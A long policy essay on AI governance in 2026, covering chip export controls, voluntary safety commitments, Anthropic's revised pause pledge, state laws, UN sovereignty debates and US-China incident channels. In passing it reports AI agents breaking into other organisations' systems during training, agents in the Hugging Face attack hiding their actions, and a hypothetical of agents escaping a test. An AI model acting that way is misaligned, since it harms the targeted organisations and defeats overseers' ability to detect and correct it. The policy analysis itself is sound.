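The controls have not ended talks on AI. Three days after BIS released the November rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed arms treaties while the West restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, so rivals can negotiate without much trust.

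The unpredictability of US export controls may do more damage than the controls themselves. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, stopped them and allowed them again within about four months. It now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although many lawyers had read the rules differently. If China accepted inspections in return for a promise of American chips, it would have good reason to doubt that the promise would last as long as the inspections.

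The controls also affect countries that are not rivals of the United States. The November rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian company can. Singapore faces the licence requirement despite being a founding member of Pax Silica.

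Chips could be diverted to China through nearby countries, so a control that ignored those countries would be easy to evade. But BIS could exempt both American companies and local companies that keep good records. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If BIS accepted these disclosures in place of individual licences, honest Malaysian companies would have less paperwork, and inspectors would gain records that a future chip registry could use.

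## Voluntary commitments by companies and governments

Export controls restrict who may buy American chips, but they put no safety duties on the American companies that use those chips to train frontier models. Washington has relied mainly on promises for safety since 2023, and other governments have collected promises too.

### From a promise to pressure

A company first makes a public promise, such as to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. It then writes an internal policy that names the tests, the capability thresholds and the people responsible. When it releases a model, it publishes what it did, usually in a report called a system card. If the report looks bad or never appears, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares and governments can threaten to legislate.

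All that pressure depends on disclosure, because a bank choosing between two models cannot punish a broken promise it has not heard about. Investors are better placed than most to find out, since American securities law makes it risky to mislead them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such a warning mainly protects a company from lawsuits, and many investors will read it and buy the shares anyway.

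Ordinary consumer law gives voluntary commitments some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its own policies, but only if the company's promise is specific enough to be broken. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", meaning attempts to make a model misbehave. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, publish their models' limitations and research risks such as discrimination. No commitment required a company to hold back a model that failed its tests, and several covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The commitments were to last "until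 regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

The G7's Hiroshima code followed in October 2023, with eleven actions for developers. The first is to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". The code also rules out developing or deploying systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights, but does not define "substantial".

The OECD added a reporting framework to the code in February 2025. Developers answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle*, a declaration on culture and AI, is too generous in describing the framework as a way to verify how far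 companies comply. However, all companies get the same questions, so a reader can see who avoided one.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further than other voluntary commitments. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that sixteen companies agreed to assess their frontier models and set thresholds at which the risks would become "intolerable". If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later, and the signatories include Chinese companies. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid having to stop development or deployment by setting them high.

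### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026, within three months of the Hugging Face incident. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

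- internal controls during training and deployment, partly to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The first layer improves on many earlier promises because it covers training, when OpenAI's agents caused much of their trouble. The third layer is weaker than it appears because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they should operate. An alarm designed to go off only after an agent has spent an hour inside someone else's network could therefore pass the audit.

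The accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards. The quoted text does not require them to publish the audits or report incidents to outsiders, so customers and investors may have little to react to.

According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its agents first broke into other organisations' systems. An internal team is of limited use if executives can ignore it. A board committee might help by giving the team somewhere else to raise concerns, provided that its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

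Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The text is consistent with Amodei's view, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Paris Call

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told G7 leaders in June 2026 that companies should not shape AI's future alone. He asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Macron held a follow-up meeting, partly online, on 9 November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the accord, the Paris Call contains promises by governments as well as companies.

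ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the voluntary commitments. Developers will publish their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together they will build a common evaluation framework, using the work of the international network of AI institutes, and put the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

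The repository may be the most useful of these. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* explains that a standard format would let readers compare different companies' models. Readers could also easily check whether the signatories had kept this promise by seeing whether the repository exists.

Reports of who signed the Paris Call differ, mostly because the list grew:

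| Date in November 2026 | States | AI developers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 10 | Canadian prime minister's office |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | Amandeep Singh Gill |
| 23 | 18 | 11 | Emmanuel Macron |

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first six states to endorse, and also lists four civil society organisations. Global News includes Japan among the initial endorsers, but it may have confused attending with signing, since Japan's prime minister attended the meeting, as did Britain's. The US Treasury secretary also attended, but the United States did not sign. Macron blurred the difference when he wrote that he had secured "commitments from everyone", in a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*.

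China, Google and Meta also did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, so no single text covers all the large American developers.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the commitments, but that they would never work without "teeth", meaning regulators who follow up. Governments that invest in developers also have a reason not to look for broken promises. Canada's government had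 just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed.

To address the lack of penalties, Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles, dpa-AFX reported. This would give the Paris Call a penalty that companies care about without creating a new agency. Google and Meta would probably sign rather than give up their European customers.

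But a signature is a poor test for a market regulator, since a company could sign and do nothing. Officials would have to decide whether each developer had let "qualified" experts evaluate its model, and a court would expect them to define "qualified". The promise would then effectively be a regulation. France also could not easily do this alone, because the EU sets the rules for AI models in its single market. Macron's most practical route would be to get the repository and the incident alerts added to the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission already uses when it enforces the AI Act.

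The five sets of promises differ most in what a company should do about a model that is too dangerous:

| Commitment | Who checks | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | The company and outside testers | No duty to stop |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | The company, in answers to the OECD | Do not develop or deploy in ways that pose substantial risks |
| Seoul, 2024 | Mostly the company | Do not develop or deploy |
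| White House Accord, 2026 | An outside auditor and a board committee | Fix the problem |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Qualified independent experts | Be able to interrupt the model |

Outside checking has become firmer since 2023, while the promise to stop has become weaker.

### Studies of whether companies kept their promises

The most direct test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, published in August 2025. They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme, then looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept its promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

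Some of those zeros may be unfair, because a company that guards its model weights well has good reasons not to publish the details, and companies that disclosed nothing were scored as failing. OpenAI's top score also calls for some caution, because the study measured whether companies showed that they had kept their promises, and a company can do that and still have unsafe models. A year after the study appeared, OpenAI was explaining how its agents had got into another company's systems.

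SaferAI, a French non-profit that later signed the Paris Call, examined the policies companies wrote after Seoul. Its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of these policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 52%. Most of the companies had not specified what level of AI capability would make them pause development, although they had promised something close to this in Seoul.

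The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 graded eight companies on 35 indicators, and none scored above a C+. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it may have chosen stricter indicators than a company would accept. All three studies predate the incidents of 2026, and the accord and the Paris Call are too new to score fairly.

Missed deadlines are easier to judge than overall scores. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. Also in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Both companies received some bad publicity and continued selling their models.

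### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. If a model's abilities reached a higher level before the company had those safeguards ready, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Under the policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the next level of safeguards, including extra filters and tighter security, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Shortly before the release, however, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. An October 2024 edition of the policy had also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor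 was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that exception the general approach. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

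Anthropic's reason, as its chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME, was that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. If the most careful developer drops out, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may be no safer.

That argument is coherent, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. Anthropic made the original pledge partly to get others to copy it. OpenAI published a framework with a similar format within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, and the Seoul commitments included the idea of thresholds. Other companies were less willing to accept the constraints. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Once several companies have such an exception, each can cite the others to justify relaxing its own safeguards.

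The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model if its risks are intolerable. That promise contains no exception for a company that is behind a rival. The governments that had welcomed the promise had no power to hold Anthropic to it.

Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training in August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is winning the AI race, the company may now have a lead that counts as a reason to pause under its policy. Anthropic decides whether that lead is "significant", but an outsider ought to make that kind of judgment.

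### Speed and detail without penalties

One argument for voluntary commitments is that they can be agreed faster than legislation. The White House reached its accord within months of the Hugging Face incident, while the AI Act took years.

Voluntary commitments can also be more detailed than a law. Anthropic's policy specified which abilities to test for and which security measures to add, and its engineers could revise it as they learned. But companies write these detailed policies themselves and can change them without a government's consent. The commitments they make in front of governments are much vaguer.

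Without penalties, promises work best when they are easy to keep. Companies have been fairly willing to publish system cards and pay for outside tests. A long pause could cost a company billions and lose it customers to a rival, and Anthropic's experience suggests that companies will weaken a promise to pause as the time to keep it approaches. Voluntary commitments are therefore useful for finding out which tests and reports are practical, but they do little to guarantee that anyone will stop.

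### When promises become law

Some of the promises made in 2023 soon became binding. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Since then, US states have done more than the federal government to make such promises enforceable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking their own policy can now be illegal. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in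 annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

California law still lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have to keep only their current promises. Requiring notice before a weaker policy takes effect would be a modest improvement, because customers and officials could object in time.

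In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully. The law that passed a year later mostly requires what leading companies were already doing voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed it. This suggests that a promise is likely to become law when several companies already keep it, the cost is known, and legislators want other companies to do the same. The promise not to develop an intolerably dangerous model meets none of these conditions yet.

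New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois has laws on how people use AI. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and must tell them when using it for decisions such as hiring. In 2023 developers had promised only to research discrimination. Another law, from August 2025, bars AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000.

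These laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he wants a single national policy. If Congress replaced California's law with the text of the White House Accord, the public would lose the published frameworks and incident reports but gain outside auditors and board committees, which California does not require. A federal law could include all four, and the six companies that signed the accord have each already promised the auditors and committees.

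## Sovereignty and membership: who may set rules for whom

The US federal government and the states disagree about who should regulate AI companies. Governments at the UN are having the same argument on a larger scale, and almost all say they are defending sovereignty, though they often mean different things by the word.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty can mean freedom from outside rules. The United States would lose some of that freedom if an international agency could delay the release of an American model.

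Sovereignty can also mean an equal say in making the rules. Lesotho would give up some freedom by joining an AI treaty, but it might accept this if its vote counted as much as China's in drafting it.

Sovereignty can also mean the practical ability to govern AI at home. A country can have a strict AI law and a seat in every UN meeting but nobody who can test a model or trace an attack.

These aims can conflict. A treaty that made developers share their test results with every government would give the United States less freedom from outside rules, but it would help Kenya decide which models its banks should use.

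| Party | What it mainly means by sovereignty | What it wants for AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Freedom from outside rules | National regulation, no global regulator |
| China | Freedom to choose technology, an equal say | Rules made through the UN, no exclusive technology groups |
| Many developing countries | An equal say, practical ability | Votes, money, computing power and training |
| EU | Practical ability, through its own law | Shared rules, and EU law for anyone who sells there |

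### The American position

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the Trump administration's view at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he thought were holding back progress.

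Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (Daily Tribune, 2026). But the administration does not oppose all cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said officials were still talking to allies about joint responses to certain national security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

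American behaviour in UN votes has changed more than once:

- March 2024: led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI
- July 2024: supported the Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building
- August 2025: let the resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue pass without a vote
- February 2026: voted against the panel's members, joined only by Paraguay
- October 2026: voted against negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons
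- November 2026: objected to the Russian draft on AI

President Biden was in office for the two votes in 2024, which explains much of the difference. It does not explain why the Trump administration let the Assembly create two new bodies in August 2025, a month before Kratsios rejected global governance. Officials may have seen little reason to block bodies that could not control anyone, but then it is odd that they voted against the panel's members six months later.

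*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI alone with the views of even Xi Jinping. The February vote supports the idea that Washington is isolated, but the November vote does not, because 57 states voted against the Russian draft.

The best argument for the American position is that Americans can vote out a member of Congress who writes a bad AI law, but not an international regulator. Many of the governments that would help choose that regulator do not hold free elections. In September 2026, Kratsios said, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," and told other countries to do the same, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

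This works well for a chatbot that a hospital in Ohio uses to sort its patients, but badly for an agent that robs a bank in Barbados. Barbadians cannot vote out the American politicians who decided how carefully the agent's developer had to test it. Their own government can regulate what companies sell in Barbados, but not how they train models in California.

The United States does not follow the principle consistently either. Its export controls can bind a factory in Taiwan and a data centre in Malaysia, even though their owners cannot vote in American elections.

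When American officials talk about other countries' sovereignty, they usually mean practical ability. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios offered partners infrastructure built by American companies: "They build it; it's yours." He said they could adapt American open-source models to their own languages and keep sensitive data within their borders. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists further offers, including a "Tech Corps" of volunteer experts to help with AI in public services. Developing countries could also get money for infrastructure from the World Bank and two American government lenders.

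A country that accepted would benefit, but owning a data centre does not guarantee access to the models that run in it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. An open-weight model would have kept running. A partner that wants to be independent of Washington therefore has to accept open-weight models, which are usually some months behind the best.

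### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

A year after Kratsios's first speech, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired another Security Council discussion of AI. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he preferred the name "superintelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". American officials now use the term for AI in general, which makes their statements confusing to anyone who uses it for systems far more capable than people.

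Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people should shape those decisions (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He added that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

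Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific. He thought that the misuse of models and the loss of control over them were serious enough to concern the Council. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) gives his three suggestions:

- narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- evaluation systems that keep up with AI development
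- common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse

He also wanted an international system for reporting serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be easy to agree on but would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop them by any method. The convention has no inspectors, though, and its drafters were not thinking of AI companies. An agreement would be more useful if it obliged governments to make developers test whether their models can help people develop these weapons and block requests for such help.

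Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. This promise is hard to reconcile with the policy Anthropic adopted in February, under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was less worried about powerful AI than about only a few companies and countries having it. He recommended open-source models as a remedy. His company's business depends on people sharing such models, but it had also just been attacked by AI agents and, he said, had used AI to defend itself. Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN panel, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because they had chosen to race.

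Speaking for the US government, Kratsios said that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", as MeriTalk reported. He also said that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). But he was willing to share best practices, and he described domestic efforts such as working with developers on tests and setting up clearinghouses for information about software flaws.

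In 2025 Kratsios had treated talk of extreme risk as a distraction, but in 2026 he said that the United States was already managing the dangers. The second argument is easier to check, because other governments can ask to see the tests. It is also a weaker argument against common standards, because a country that already tests its models well would lose little by agreeing to do so.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, answered that opposition to global rules would help "some major powers" keep their technological superiority, CNews reported. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI products. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and warned that they would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. According to Xinhua, he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and developing countries to have more say.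 He also invited more states to join China's new organisation, WAICO.

Fu's remark about small circles fits Pax Silica, the American-led supply partnership, quite well. But the right to choose technology, which he invoked, seems to belong to governments rather than companies, since Beijing has restricted imports of American chips that Chinese firms wanted to buy. If the global framework requires broad consensus, as he proposed, China will be able to resist any part it dislikes.

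The Council's members did not resolve their disagreement in New York. Either the United States or China could have vetoed an order on AI in any case.

### What developing countries want

Some developing countries worry that richer ones will use "safety" to keep AI from them. Renata Dwan linked this fear to nuclear non-proliferation when she spoke to Goldberg.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons that they could still have nuclear power. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for selling nuclear technology. The conditions had a good security reason, but buyers had to accept rules that the sellers had written.

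Something similar could happen with AI. Suppliers might agree to sell advanced chips only to countries that met their safety standards, then keep raising the standards.

At the Council's 2025 meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected that a small number of countries and companies both develop AI and write the rules for it, and he asked for technology transfer as well as rules. Pakistan's defence minister said that developing countries needed "capacity, access, and voice" in AI governance. Both wanted their countries to help write international rules and to be able to use the technology, whereas Washington wants to be free of international rules.

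Safety and access to AI sometimes go together. A clinic gains little from a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in the local language, so testing is part of useful access. But a government needs people who can do the testing. According to Global Issues, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for cyberattacks. He cited a World Bank count of 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, so at least 19 or so have no team.

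The UN can help through a network for AI capacity-building, which now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, as WAM (2026) reported. It could also help through Guterres's proposed fund of about $3 billion, which has no named donors, according to Berliner Zeitung.

Three billion dollars would not turn poorer countries into frontier developers. At $25,000 each, it would buy 120,000 advanced chips, fewer than the roughly 146,000 needed for the large training run in the section on verification, and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. But the money could do a lot for safety. Divided equally among the 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions outside the UN, it would give each about $25 million, enough to run a testing and incident-response team costing $2 million a year for more than a decade. If the fund falls short of its target, it should pay for these teams before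 chips.

Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never contributed to an AI debate before. He must have meant this more narrowly than it sounds, since all UN members could take part in the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions. Even so, diplomats new to a technical subject will find it hard to influence a draft that others have worked on for months.

### The European view

European governments accept common rules more readily than Washington does. At the Council's 2025 meeting, France called for inclusive, multilateral governance based on international law. Barrot asked for an international framework again in 2026. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

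The EU also applies its AI Act to foreign developers that sell there. An American company might object that nobody in California voted for the European Parliament. The European answer is that every country sets conditions for imports. A farmer in Iowa who wants to sell beef in France has to meet European food rules, and can avoid them by selling somewhere else. This answer is good as long as the EU regulates what enters its market, but weaker if it tries to control a training run in Texas before the company has offered anything to Europeans.

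France also warned in 2025 that separate sets of rules would lead to competition between rival models of regulation. European law contributes to that problem whenever other countries do not copy it. A common framework would reduce the problem, but the EU might have to accept some rules weaker than its own.

Smaller countries would need partners to set AI rules with as much influence as the EU's. The EU has about 450 million people, while Barbados has fewer than 300,000, so shared rules matter more to Barbados than to Germany, which is already an EU member.

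### All states, a willing group or two powers

Governments have tried three kinds of membership for AI agreements since 2024.

| | All UN members | A club of the willing | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Global Dialogue | Call for Control | AI dialogue of September 2026 |
| Members | 193 states | 32 states and the European Commission | 2 states |
| Share of the leading compute | All of it | Less than a tenth | About nine-tenths |
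| Main advantage | Everyone can take part | Members already agree on the aim | They could limit most frontier training |
| Main weakness | The least willing states hold the others back | The main developers' governments can stay out | Everyone else has to live with the result |

A club of governments can add members, and it may influence companies whose governments refuse to join. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States stayed out of the Call for Control. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not.

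In practice, governments seem to object mainly to clubs they are not in. Russia has been one of the harshest critics of clubs. In the Council in 2025, its representative attacked the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits for leaving out most countries, and reasonably asked who would decide what counted as responsible use of AI. Ten months later, Russia helped found WAICO, whose 38 members are also a minority of the world's states.

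The G20 falls somewhere between the UN and Western approaches. It includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union, so Miliband will have most of the governments that matter for frontier AI in one forum. However, the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements.

### The US-China dialogue since September

Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 and 25 September, just after the Security Council meeting. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

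Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that such an incident was not deliberate. An early warning with technical details the other side could check would help.

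The two texts leave out the details needed to make it work. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, wants to know what counts as an "incident" and who will answer at each end. A stolen model, a hacked bank and a market crash would involve different officials. Both governments also depend on companies to report incidents quickly, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide what they had done.

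Progress since then has been slow but steady:

- **Early November.** Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange testing methods, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In the same speech he warned against illusions about their differences, the Azerbaijani news agency Report added.
- **19 November.** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.
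- **20 November.** Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The military promise could be the most important of these. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "involved" is vague, and could describe an officer who approves fifty targets a minute on a computer's advice, with no time to judge any of them. So far the public has only Bessent's summary of the promise, not an agreed text.

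An earlier hotline suggests how the AI channel might fail. Beijing suspended a line to Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore contact but used the channel very little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If a government cuts off a channel to show its anger, it will lose the channel when it is most useful. The two countries could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the AI channel and promising to keep it open during political disputes.

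Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump can approve the talks because he is confident the United States is ahead, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A published definition of an incident would be a realistic result.

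### Legitimate but slow, or effective but unaccepted

People who compare these memberships often reach a pessimistic conclusion. Their argument has four premises:

1. A body open to every state has the best claim to make rules for everyone.
2. The more states take part, the longer they take to agree.
3. A few powerful states can agree quickly and make their rules work.
4. Countries that had no part in writing rules will not accept them.

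If all of these are true, governments have to choose between rules that come too late and rules that most of the world ignores.

Universal membership gives a body a better claim to make rules, but only if members can influence the result. A delegate who first sees a technical text on the day of the vote has an equal vote but very little influence. An open process also doesn't guarantee support. All UN members could vote on the Russian draft, and fewer than half voted for it. For these reasons, the funding for expertise also supports the body's legitimacy.

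A body's size affects its speed less than the reputation of large bodies suggests. Many UN procedures do date from the age of telegrams, as the Stimson Center observes. But after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states negotiating at the IAEA took five months to adopt a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later. The EU, with only 27 members, needed over five years to get from a proposed AI Act to enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. Talks on autonomous weapons have dragged on because they threaten things that armies want, and because any one of 128 countries can block a decision. A universal body can be quick when it asks for something modest after a frightening event, especially if no single state can stop it.

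Small groups can reach agreements quickly. In July 1963, after years of arguing over the subject, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text of their partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks. The ban also worked, because the three countries were doing most of the testing. The United States and China are in a similar position with frontier AI, so an agreement between them could be effective, but only if both wanted one. So far they have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to limit anything.

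States usually accept rules they did not write. More than 100 signed the test ban, though France and China refused, and nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including many that resent it. The test ban caused less resentment because it mainly restricted the countries that wrote it and reduced the radioactive fallout reaching everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let its most powerful members keep weapons that it denied to the rest.

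Kenya and Barbados would probably welcome an agreement between the United States and China to limit their own largest AI training runs. They would not welcome one that limits who else may buy chips, however good the safety reasons. Governments should therefore worry more about who has to obey a rule than about how many countries write it.

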